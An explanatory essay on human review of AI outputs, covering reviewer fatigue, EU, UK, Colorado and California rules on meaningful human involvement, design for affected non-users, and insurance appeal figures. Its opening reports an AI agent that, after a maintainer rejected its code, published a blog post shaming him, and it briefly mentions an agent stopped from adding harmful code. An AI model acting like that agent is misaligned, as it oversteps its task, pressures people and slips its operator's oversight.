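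The agent then published a 1,100-word blog post that accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and tried to shame him into accepting the code. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to its post and had not read his account. This was an informal count, and people who comment may not be typical readers. Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply. He was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked, and he doubts that the next people attacked this way will be as prepared.

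The agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He had told the agent to find projects, submit code and blog about its work. When it reported a comment from someone else, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me", as quoted in a follow-up post by Shambaugh. In his written instructions for the agent's personality, he also told it to have strong opinions and not to back down.

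Nobody has confirmed the operator's account, though Shambaugh believes it. Activity records show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. This suggests that the agent was running by itself, but the operator could still have told it to retaliate before or during that period. The operator left it running for six days after the attack, then apologised to Shambaugh "if" the experiment had harmed him. The agent's account on GitHub, the site where it submitted code, is no longer active.

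If the operator is telling the truth, nobody reviewed the post. Even if he had read everything first, Shambaugh would have had only limited protection. The operator wanted to see whether his agent could get code into scientific software, and the post was an attempt to do that. He had no professional duty to Shambaugh and, being anonymous, little reputation to lose.

The same conflict can arise in ordinary uses of agents. Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to collect overdue rent, and it drafts an email telling the tenant she could be evicted within a week, although the law gives her two months. The landlord reads every word, thinks the email sounds firm enough and approves it. He may not know the law either, but he has no reason to look it up because the mistake works in his favour. He would probably have checked if the draft had wrongly given her a year.

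Agents can also make their users less able to review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that an agent's user has to pursue a goal while judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. Many agents ask for permission so often that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

Long use may make the problem worse. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the "irony of automation", an idea from 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. They cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. They base their argument on other people's studies, many of them about programmers or older kinds of automation, so the paper does not show how quickly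 people who use agents to send emails lose the habit of checking.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build deliberate pauses into agents, and that employers rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. These measures would help users who want to check but are tired or overwhelmed. They would do less for the tenant, because rest does not change the landlord's interest in collecting rent.

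The people whom an agent contacts can sometimes review its output. Shambaugh did so when he rejected an agent's code for matplotlib, and the project later decided that the change was not worth making anyway. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes another incident, disclosed by the UK AI Security Institute in 2026, in which a human reviewer stopped an agent from adding harmful code to an open-source project. But outsiders can refuse only what needs their consent, so Shambaugh could not stop the agent from posting its opinion of him online.

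### What better reviewers could have prevented

One way to separate the reviewer's failures from the organisation's is to imagine a more skilled and conscientious reviewer with the same workload, information and powers.

| Case | What a better reviewer could have done | What the organisation needed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Rescued a small share of patients | Workload, access to records, scorecards |
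| Dutch tax authority | Ignored some trivial mistakes, if the rules allowed | Reasons for each flag, repayment rules |
| Fargo police | Checked the alibi before seeking an arrest | Evidence required after a match, tracking of people in custody |
| Summer supplement | Looked up the titles | A named person to check bought-in content |
| Ars Technica | Compared the quotations with the blog | A second check on quotations |
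| Matplotlib | Stopped the post, if willing | A reviewer who did not share the agent's aim |

Better reviewers would have made the most difference in Fargo and in the two publishing cases. The evidence was easy to find, and the effort of checking it would have been very small compared with the harm. But an organisation that relies on reviewers to think of the right check will sometimes employ one who doesn't. The Fargo police could have required detectives to record at least one piece of evidence unrelated to the suspect's appearance before asking for a warrant. That rule would have helped Lipps whichever detective had her case.

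A more conscientious doctor would have changed little at Cigna. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter would have needed 3,000 hours to spend three minutes on each of her 60,000 monthly claims. In a normal working month of 160 hours, she could have reviewed about 3,200, or roughly 5%. Cigna would have had to hire 18 more doctors to review the rest at the same speed, or pay more claims without review. An individual doctor could not make either change, and her scorecard would have ranked her the slowest in the company.

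The Dutch officials were in a similar position. They could have asked why the model had flagged a family, but other people controlled the answer and had decided how much a family must repay for a missing signature.

A reviewer's loyalty is harder to fix than their workload or the information they have, because the person who runs an agent may have no employer to change the rules. A company whose agents write to customers could have those messages reviewed by staff who have no sales or collection targets, but a private landlord has no such staff. The tenant then has to rely on the agent's developer, who could make the agent check legal claims before sending them, or on someone she can ask for help after the email arrives.

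## What the law accepts as human review

AI laws treat human review as an exemption, a duty or a remedy. An exemption reduces an organisation's obligations to people if someone has checked the output. A duty bars anyone from using the system without a reviewer. A remedy lets people ask for a review after a bad result. A weak definition of review does the most damage when review is an exemption, because a glance at the output can then be enough to deny a reader an AI label or a job applicant the right to object.

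### Text for the public: Article 50(4)

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required deployers to tell readers when AI generated or altered a text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. Deployers are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Deepfakes have no such exemption, so a broadcaster that shows a realistic AI-made video of a politician must disclose that AI made it, even if an editor has approved it.

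The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain what counts as review. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text, at minimum by checking its facts. An editor can also satisfy the test by exercising real control over the text, with authority to change or reject it on substantive grounds. Grammar checks, quick approvals, written policies that nobody applied and checks by another AI do not count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50(4) means.

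The exemption ends if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. Suppose an editor approves an AI-written report saying that a council has voted to consult on closing a library. AI software then shortens the report for the newspaper's app and writes that the council has voted to close the library. The short version needs a label unless someone reviews it too.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission expects publishers to make the name and contact details of the responsible person or organisation easy for readers to find. This information would have helped readers of the summer supplement that listed invented books.

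However, Article 50(4) applies to deployers, and a newspaper that buys finished content may not be one. Under the guidelines, for example, a company that commissions an advertising agency without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, the duty to label a bought-in supplement might fall on the supplier rather than the newspaper.

The rule also does not cover private messages. A text counts as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, and the guidelines expressly exclude professional correspondence between individuals. A European hospital could therefore send the woman with the tablet an unchecked AI reply without breaching Article 50(4).

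### What readers gain and lose

Readers can benefit when a review replaces a label. A fact-check might correct a wrong dose in a health article, which a label does not do. Gallegos and colleagues found that labels barely changed how much a message persuaded its readers, so many people would be better off with a checked article than with a labelled one that nobody had reviewed.

The exemption leaves readers unable to tell how an article was made. A journalist's own article, an AI article that an editor has checked thoroughly, and an AI article whose publisher wrongly claims the exemption all appear without a label. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page lists the authorities that enforce the rule. The Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, but a reader first needs some reason to be suspicious.

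Fact-checking can also leave a slant uncorrected. An editor who verified every sentence of a one-sided article would probably meet the Commission's minimum, and readers would not learn that an AI had chosen which facts to include. A publisher can both review the article and label it.

### Decisions about people: GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejection for a job or a loan will usually qualify. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

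European data protection regulators said in guidance issued in 2018 that an employer cannot avoid these rules by having someone click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

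The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

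The judgment makes it harder to avoid the law by having a person sign off on an AI's output, but it does not settle how strongly that person must rely on the output for the law to apply. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed the AI's grades so loosely that a court would be unlikely to call it strong reliance, yet the biased AI still led them to favour men. Women who missed out on jobs this way would probably have to use discrimination law instead.

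Companies can face large fines for leaving people out of decisions. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions about drivers. Software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and permanently closed some accounts with low ratings. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers these decisions were automated. Uber is appealing and says people now take part in such decisions.

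The case began with 171 French drivers, who at least knew they had lost access to their accounts. A job applicant who gets an ordinary rejection email may not know that software was involved.

### The British rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed its limits on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on these decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can generally let software make significant decisions alone. They must tell people about each decision and let them give their views, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

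People have these rights only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not fully define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can also declare by regulation that particular kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful.

In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a demanding standard for human review. It said a human's mere presence "is not enough to constitute meaningful human involvement or intervention" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee argued that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time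 available.

Many conscientious reviewers would struggle to meet the committee's standard. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, even doctors who had already judged a heart sound themselves abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's advice. An employer who could show that a recruiter had read every CV might still be unable to show that the ranking had not influenced her opinion.

The committee's recommendations, which include an AI Bill, do not bind the government. The deadline for a response passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

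Public bodies in Britain also have an older duty, which applies with or without AI, to inform themselves properly before making a decision. In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside council, near Manchester, to carry out a plan to abolish its grammar schools, although voters had just elected councillors who opposed it. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information" to answer it.

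The *Tameside* duty could help someone like the Dutch parents whose benefit applications a model had flagged without giving reasons. A British official handling such an application would have to consider whether a score could answer the legal question, and then make reasonable inquiries. The duty still applies when a person has signed the decision. But courts give public bodies a lot of freedom to decide how much inquiry is enough, and claimants normally have to go to court within three months. The duty does not apply to private employers or banks.

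### Articles 14 and 86 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The reviewer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

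These articles address the reviewer's judgement and power in some detail, but they do not set a minimum time per case or a minimum share of errors the reviewer must catch. A trained recruiter with an override button might look like an effective overseer even if she had to review 200 applications in a morning, although a regulator could argue that she lacked support.

Article 86 gives decision subjects the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly harms their interests. The explanation must cover what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right can apply even when a human made the final decision, which makes it broader than Article 22, but it does not oblige anyone to decide again.

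Neither article helps job applicants much yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the requirements start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so people probably can't rely on it until those rules apply.

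### Colorado and California

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers AI and other software that "materially influences" an important decision, even if a person makes the final choice. It applies to employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential public services, and protects job applicants who live in the state.

An output has material influence if it affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which accompanied the draft rules in August, says that a factor can be more than trivial even if others mattered more. It also proposes asking whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the software's output.

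The state's Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the key provision. An output is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided had:

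- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and expertise to do so.

A decision that departed from the output also counts as evidence. One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but she can probably rebut it if she has evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she simply hires the person at the top of the list.

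An employer that cannot rebut the presumption has to tell a rejected applicant within 30 days how the tool was involved. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the employer to describe the human reviewers' role as well as the software's, and to disclose any score that was a main reason for the rejection. An explanation that merely cited "internal standards" would not be enough.

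The applicant can then ask for a human to review the decision. According to Staney, the employer has to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, without help from AI.

California has rules that start on the same day but treat human involvement differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules cover only technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They don't cover a decision if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it and any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. They also leave out many smaller businesses. So the hiring manager who interviews everyone would probably be exempt in California without having to overcome a presumption, whereas in Colorado she would need evidence to do so.

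### Twenty seconds with a ranked list

Suppose a delivery company gets 200 applications for a warehouse manager job, and an AI tool ranks them. A recruiter looks at the list for 20 seconds, invites the top ten to interview and rejects the rest without opening a CV. One of those rejected is Nadia, who came 64th because the tool recorded her five years in a supermarket's depot as shop work.

Article 50(4) doesn't protect Nadia, because neither the list nor her rejection email is a publication. *Tameside* doesn't either, because the employer is a private company. If she and the company were in the relevant jurisdiction, the other rules would probably apply as follows.

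| Rules | Would 20 seconds count as enough? | What Nadia could get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Almost certainly not | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision, which may itself be unlawful |
| UK rules | Probably not | Information, a chance to make her case, human intervention |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Unclear, as there is no minimum time | An explanation, but no new decision |
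| Colorado | No | An explanation, correction of factual errors, a human review |
| California | No | Information about the decision, and possibly an opt-out or appeal |

In California, the employer need not offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Colorado lets Nadia correct the record of where she worked, but not the score. She would need the human review for the correction to affect the decision.

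That review could come too late. If the company rejected her on 1 February 2027, it would have until 3 March to send the explanation. If she asked for a review on 3 March, the company would have until 17 April to finish it, and someone else might already be running the warehouse by then.

The case is harder if the recruiter spends the afternoon carefully reading the 30 highest-ranked CVs. The company has records to prove that she reviewed those applicants properly, but nobody has looked at Nadia's CV, because the AI ranked it below them. A regulator that asked only whether the recruiter had done real work would miss this. Colorado's August notice addressed the problem by presuming influence whenever an output "constrains an option set", as the ranking did here.

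### Whether exemptions reward token review

Critics object that exempting reviewed decisions encourages employers to do as little review as possible. The delivery company could read all 200 CVs, which would take almost seven hours at two minutes each. Or it could admit that software rejected most applicants and deal with their objections, which would take ten hours if 20 people objected and each case took half an hour. The quickest option is to have the recruiter look at the list for 20 seconds and say that a human decided.

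If the last option counts as review, it is by far the cheapest. It also leaves Nadia worse off than if the company had used no reviewer, because she loses the right to object without getting a real review.

Defenders of the exemption reply that the law should apply a stricter test. If only real review counts, they argue, the company must either read the CVs or give applicants their rights, and Nadia benefits either way. The exemption then gives the company a reason to pay for review. The Commission's fact-checking minimum and California's three conditions follow this approach, and Colorado requires the employer to produce the evidence.

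The reply makes a convincing case for what the test should be, but applying the test depends on someone finding out what the reviewer did. Nadia can't challenge a claim of human review that she has never heard. In Colorado, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and Staney notes that businesses get 60 days to correct a violation. The Attorney General has also said that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, which may leave out a recruiter who skims lists out of habit.

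Business groups think the rules are already too strict. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado to narrow its presumption to match the statute and to give businesses at least 12 months to comply. He also complained that the state had published no estimate of the cost.

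Enforcement is on hold for now because of a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that xAI sued in April over the law this one replaces. Staney says the pause lasts until two weeks after the judge rules.

Even a well-enforced test can encourage the wrong behaviour. Colorado counts a decision that departs from the AI's output as evidence of real review, and Hennis suggests that reviewers should disagree often enough to prove that they can. To pass such a test, a cautious employer might tell its recruiters to swap one name on every list, which would probably raise the false override rate.

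The tests also measure effort and authority, not whether the reviewer catches errors. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox had expertise and authority but still missed most of the errors. A recruiter could meet all of California's conditions and still overlook the mistake about Nadia's experience. She would then have no right to appeal under those rules.

Lawmakers could reduce this problem by granting some rights regardless of the quality of the review. Article 86 does this for explanations, and a legislature could do the same for notice while still exempting careful employers from more expensive duties, such as a second review. The employer could tell Nadia in one sentence of the rejection email that software ranked her 64th and that nobody opened her CV. A newspaper could likewise state that AI wrote an article and name the editor who checked it.

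## Human-centred design and people who never see the interface

The law can require an employer to tell Nadia that software ranked her, but long before then, designers decide what the recruiter sees and whether Nadia can correct the record of her five years in a supermarket depot. Many designers practise *human-centred design*, a method that starts from the needs of the people a system serves or affects, but they mostly study the people who use the interface.

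### What the international standard requires

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-210, 2019) is the international standard for human-centred design. It defines this as focusing on how people use a system and applying ergonomics and usability research to improve it. ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2025.

ISO chose "human-centred" over "user-centred" because the standard also covers effects on people who are not users, but it accepts that in practice the two terms often mean the same thing. The standard also defines users broadly, including people who make use of a system's output. The woman who halved her tablet after reading an AI draft might therefore count as a user, but Nadia would not, because she received only a rejection.

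To claim conformity, developers must meet the standard's requirements, but they can decline its recommendations if they state that they have done so. The full text, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023), requires developers to identify the relevant stakeholder groups, describe their main goals and constraints, and evaluate the design from the users' perspective. It only recommends finding out what other stakeholders need. A company could therefore list applicants as a group affected by its hiring tool and still conform without speaking to any of them.

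The standard recognises that users' requirements can contradict those of other stakeholders, but its advice on trade-offs mainly concerns conflicts between users' own requirements, such as speed and accuracy.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value-sensitive design uses the term *indirect stakeholders* for people who are affected by a system without interacting with it or its output. Those who do interact with either are *direct stakeholders*. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, gives the example of medical records software, which developers have often designed for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses with too little regard for patients' privacy.

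They also separate usability from ethics, using an example from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen. In it, software asks people claiming unemployment benefit many personal questions and looks for inconsistencies that suggest fraud. The claimants might find the software very easy to use and still object to the intrusion.

Researchers tested whether a live video of a public plaza could replace an office window. The people crossing the plaza did not know they were on screen, so the researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. They also asked the people in the office some of the same questions. Men in the plaza were more worried about the display of people's images than men who had watched the screen. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had interviewed only the office workers.

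The two methods would lead a developer to study the same hiring tool differently.

| | ISO 9241-210 | Value-sensitive design |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter | The user, whose tasks and needs shape the tool | A direct stakeholder |
| The applicant | Another stakeholder, whom the developer must identify | An indirect stakeholder, whose values the developer investigates |
| Likely research | Watch recruiters make shortlists and test prototypes with them | Ask recruiters and applicants the same questions |
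| Sign of success | Recruiters get a good shortlist quickly and like the tool | Applicants can also accept how the tool treats them |

Suppose recruiters ask for a single score per applicant so they can compare applicants quickly, while applicants ask to see how the tool has recorded their past jobs. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) recommends designing a technology together with the policies around it. The developer could add a page where applicants check their record, and the employer could forbid recruiters to open the ranking until the time for corrections has passed. Nadia could then have corrected the mistake before recruiters saw the ranking.

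Value-sensitive design also leaves designers to decide whom to include. It asks them to justify which groups they involve and which they leave out, but nobody checks the justification. Friedman, Kahn and Borning support the method with case studies. These show that designers can study indirect stakeholders, but they don't show that the resulting systems treat those stakeholders better.

### When the tool works for the recruiter

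A tool can do everything its user wants and still fail the people it assesses. Suppose 30 of the 200 applicants for the warehouse job are suitable, and the recruiter needs ten to interview. Ten of the 30 learned the work in supermarket depots, as Nadia did, and the tool ranks all ten too low because it records their experience as shop work. The recruiter still finds ten suitable people among the other 20.

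This tool would do very well in a usability test. The recruiter reached her goal in 20 seconds, every person she invited was suitable, and she would happily use the tool again. But a fair choice among the 30 would have given each person a one in three chance of an interview, whereas the tool gives the depot workers no chance and the others a one in two chance. The recruiter has no reason to notice, because she found enough suitable people without the depot workers.

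User satisfaction is a poor warning sign for the same reason. In Biro and colleagues' simulated inbox, most doctors thought the AI drafts were safe to use, though they had missed most of the errors. A developer could get a better warning by adding CVs like Nadia's to the test and counting how many reach the shortlist.

Users and non-users often want the same thing. A doctor and a patient both want the dose to be right, and a clear display of the patient's kidney result helps them both. The interests of users and non-users conflict most when checking an output takes time and an error has no consequences for the user.

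### Interfaces for reviewers

Researchers have begun to apply human-centred design to the human review of AI outputs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes four workshops, each with three experts in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what would have helped and made paper mock-ups of a better interface.

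Many participants began by checking every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They asked for four things:

- a clear understanding of their task and responsibilities;
- insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches its marks;
- a meaningful part in the work;
- contact with other reviewers and with the AI.

The researchers combined these requests with a theory of what makes work satisfying and drew up 12 recommendations for designers. The workshops produced mock-ups, so they can't show how many errors such an interface would help people catch. The researchers also asked what the people checking the marks needed, not what the students needed.

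Some of the requests would probably help students too. A reviewer who knows that the AI often misreads a certain kind of answer can watch for that mistake, and a reviewer who can ask a colleague about a doubtful mark is less likely to let it through. Clear responsibilities would have helped the readers of the summer supplement, because everyone working on it assumed someone else was checking.

Participants also liked some ways of reviewing that would help only some students. One was to look for points the AI had awarded unjustly, but a reviewer who looked only for these would lower marks that were too generous and never raise marks that were too harsh. Another was to concentrate on borderline cases, which helps a student one point below a pass but not a student whom the AI has marked down by 20 points. Participants also liked to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which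 doesn't help a student whose answer is correct but muddled and therefore hard to grade.

Designers could keep the reviewer motivated and still protect these students by having the software choose part of the sample at random. The reviewer would have to read some dull answers, but every student would have a chance of a second look.

### Informedness, consent and agency

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* asks what it would take for people with only an indirect relationship to AI to participate meaningfully. Its researchers interviewed 12 people, drawn from AI researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They describe three ideals as rungs of a ladder, each of which depends on the one below:

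- *Informedness*: people know enough to decide whether to take part.
- *Consent*: they can agree or refuse without pressure.
- *Agency*: they can shape what comes of their participation.

Scale was the main obstacle to keeping people informed. A volunteer moderator whom the researchers call Sabrina knew that AI companies trained models on her community's posts, but many of her fellow moderators did not. Maddie, who trains models on public data, writes online articles explaining what users should know about large language models. She called such efforts "hollow" because she can't tell whether they reach the people whose data she uses.

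Consent failed when refusing meant giving up too much or when the terms changed. Sabrina could keep her posts out of AI training only by leaving the community. Fiona, a paid content moderator, agreed to a job her employer described as slightly challenging and then had to watch gruesome videos of a war in her home country. Katie, who labelled data for small payments, said most workers skip long consent forms because they aren't paid for the time it takes to read them.

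Agency was hardest to achieve because it requires someone else to give up control. Kayla, an activist, warned that people can participate without having any say over the technology. Sean, who builds AI tools for farmers, consulted them at every major step. Another developer, Spencer, said this kind of work takes time and asked for longer projects.

Twelve interviews can reveal obstacles but not how common they are. The interviewees also contributed to AI or worked on it, and the researchers did not seek out people whom an AI had assessed. Still, the ladder fits Nadia's case quite well. She is not informed, because nobody told her about the ranking. Knowing about it would not let her truly consent if refusing the tool meant giving up the job. Even if she could choose a human assessor, she would have no agency over the tool until she could get its record of her corrected.

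### Is oversight research about the wrong person?

Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually focuses on whether the professional operating the system, such as a judge, doctor or recruiter, exercises sound judgement with AI support. Ji thinks researchers should also ask whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision.

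The argument is part of a wider one about major life choices. Ji takes the term *opting* from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. It means facing a life-changing choice that you can't easily reverse and that rules out other lives you might have led. The *illusion of opting* arises when AI appears to offer such a choice but weakens a person's ability to make it. For example, a system may rank careers and make one look realistic and another hopeless before the person has worked out what she wants.

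Ji is therefore also dissatisfied with research on *recourse*, which studies how people can reverse an unfavourable decision. Through recourse, a rejected applicant might learn which qualification would have got her the job. But this approach takes the job as the goal and leaves out how she came to want it and whether she still should. If Nadia were told only that she lacked warehouse experience, she might spend a year gaining experience she already had, or give up on warehouse work.

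Ji's remedy includes *counterfactual reparation*, which means acknowledging the opportunities a person lost through a failed AI-assisted decision and making up for them. For Nadia, this would require more than an apology and a corrected file, perhaps an interview for the next vacancy.

The criticism of oversight research fairly describes work on interface design, such as the workshops on marking. It is less fair to experiments that count how many wrong outputs a reviewer misses, since those errors affect the person being judged. Ji makes a philosophical argument and does not measure how often AI weakens people's choices. Neither of Ji's opening examples, a security guard misled by a chatbot and a student choosing computer science, involves someone assessed by a professional with AI advice. But the point about the professional does not depend on those examples, because even if a reviewer corrected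 every error in Nadia's file, Nadia still could not ask a question about it.

### What a person needs to contest a decision

*Contestation* means an appeal or any other challenge by the affected person that obliges someone to look at a decision again. It can bring in facts that the original reviewer did not have. For it to work, the person needs five things:

- *Notice*: she knows that someone made a decision about her and that AI played a part.
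- *Reasons*: she knows enough about the grounds to spot a mistake.
- *A route*: she knows whom to ask, by when, and can afford to do it.
- *An independent reviewer*: the person who looks again has no stake in the first answer and can change it.
- *A remedy*: a successful challenge gives her the job, the money or the treatment, or something close to it.

Some laws now guarantee parts of this, such as an explanation or an appeal, but one missing part can make the others useless. If Nadia is notified and can appeal but isn't given reasons, she can only write that she disagrees. If she gets everything except a remedy, she may prove her point after someone else has taken the job.

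Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, studied what people want from the process of contesting a decision. In one set of interviews, about software that helps a city detect illegal holiday rentals, people saw contesting a decision as something they would do with others. Their ability to do it depended on officials who could help make sense of the case and on support from third parties. A website form would let people submit a challenge but would give them neither kind of help.

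In an online experiment, explanations and a way to appeal made people see the decision process as fairer, but there was no clear evidence that human oversight did the same. A later study found a benefit from human intervention, and people's views also depended on who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where its data came from. Yurrita Semperena concludes that organisations should see human intervention as more than a person making the final decision.

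These experiments measured whether people thought a process was fair, not whether it reached the right decision. An applicant may feel well treated by a polite appeal officer who fails to catch the software's mistake. An organisation that designed its appeals only to raise satisfaction would make the same error as one that tested a hiring tool only on recruiters, because neither would check whether applicants got the right decision.

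### How often patients appeal, and how often they win

American health insurance has unusually good figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people who qualify for Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans. They often require *prior authorisation*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. Insurers increasingly use AI in this process, but the figures cover all requests, whether or not AI was involved.

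According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019. Of those appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least in part. That comes to roughly 380,000 successful appeals and about 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

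KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, which are for 2025. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the refusals that people appealed. These figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so they do not prove that appeals have become less successful. Insurers also did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so the latest appeal rate is still 11.5%.

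### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

As with the appeals against Cigna, the people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who did not, so we cannot conclude that about four in five refusals in 2024 were wrong.

The figures are consistent with almost any error rate. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong is somewhere between about 9% and about 98%. The low end (80.7% of 11.5%) assumes that all the refusals nobody appealed were correct, and the high end assumes that all of them were wrong. The overturn rate doesn't show where in that range the true error rate falls.

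A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In that case the refusal was reasonable on the evidence available, though the patient still had to wait. Nobody appeals against an approval, so appeals can't be used to identify treatments that the insurer should have refused.

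Comparisons between insurers have the same weakness. In 2024, Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed refusals and Kaiser 51.0%, according to KFF. Centene may have made more mistakes or been more willing to admit them. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of refusals, so its figure describes a very small and probably unusual group.

### Too many people to consult

Developers could involve non-users through representatives when there are too many to interview, as with a hiring tool that may assess millions of applicants. Developers don't interview all their users either, and ISO accepts representatives when the users of a consumer product are too scattered to take part.

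But a small panel can easily miss a minority. If 5% of applicants have a background like Nadia's, a random panel of 12 has only a 46% chance of including at least one of them, while a panel of 60 has a 95% chance. A developer with a small budget would do better to seek out people from groups the tool might misjudge, although it first has to think of those groups.

Panels work less well for bystanders. Nobody could have predicted which innocent man a search engine's AI summary would accuse of a crime. A developer could still consult people who have been falsely accused, and ask how quickly they needed a correction and who had to see it.

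### Token participation

A company can also hold a consultation and ignore the answers. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* cites a review of participatory projects in which researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions rather than engage with them. Such a consultation can leave non-users worse off than having none, because the company can claim their support.

The best safeguard is to decide in advance how objections can change the design. Friedman and colleagues describe a method called *value dams and flows*, in which designers first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose, then favour the remaining options that many people like. If 6% of job applicants strongly objected to having their facial expressions scored, the designers would drop that feature even if every recruiter wanted it.

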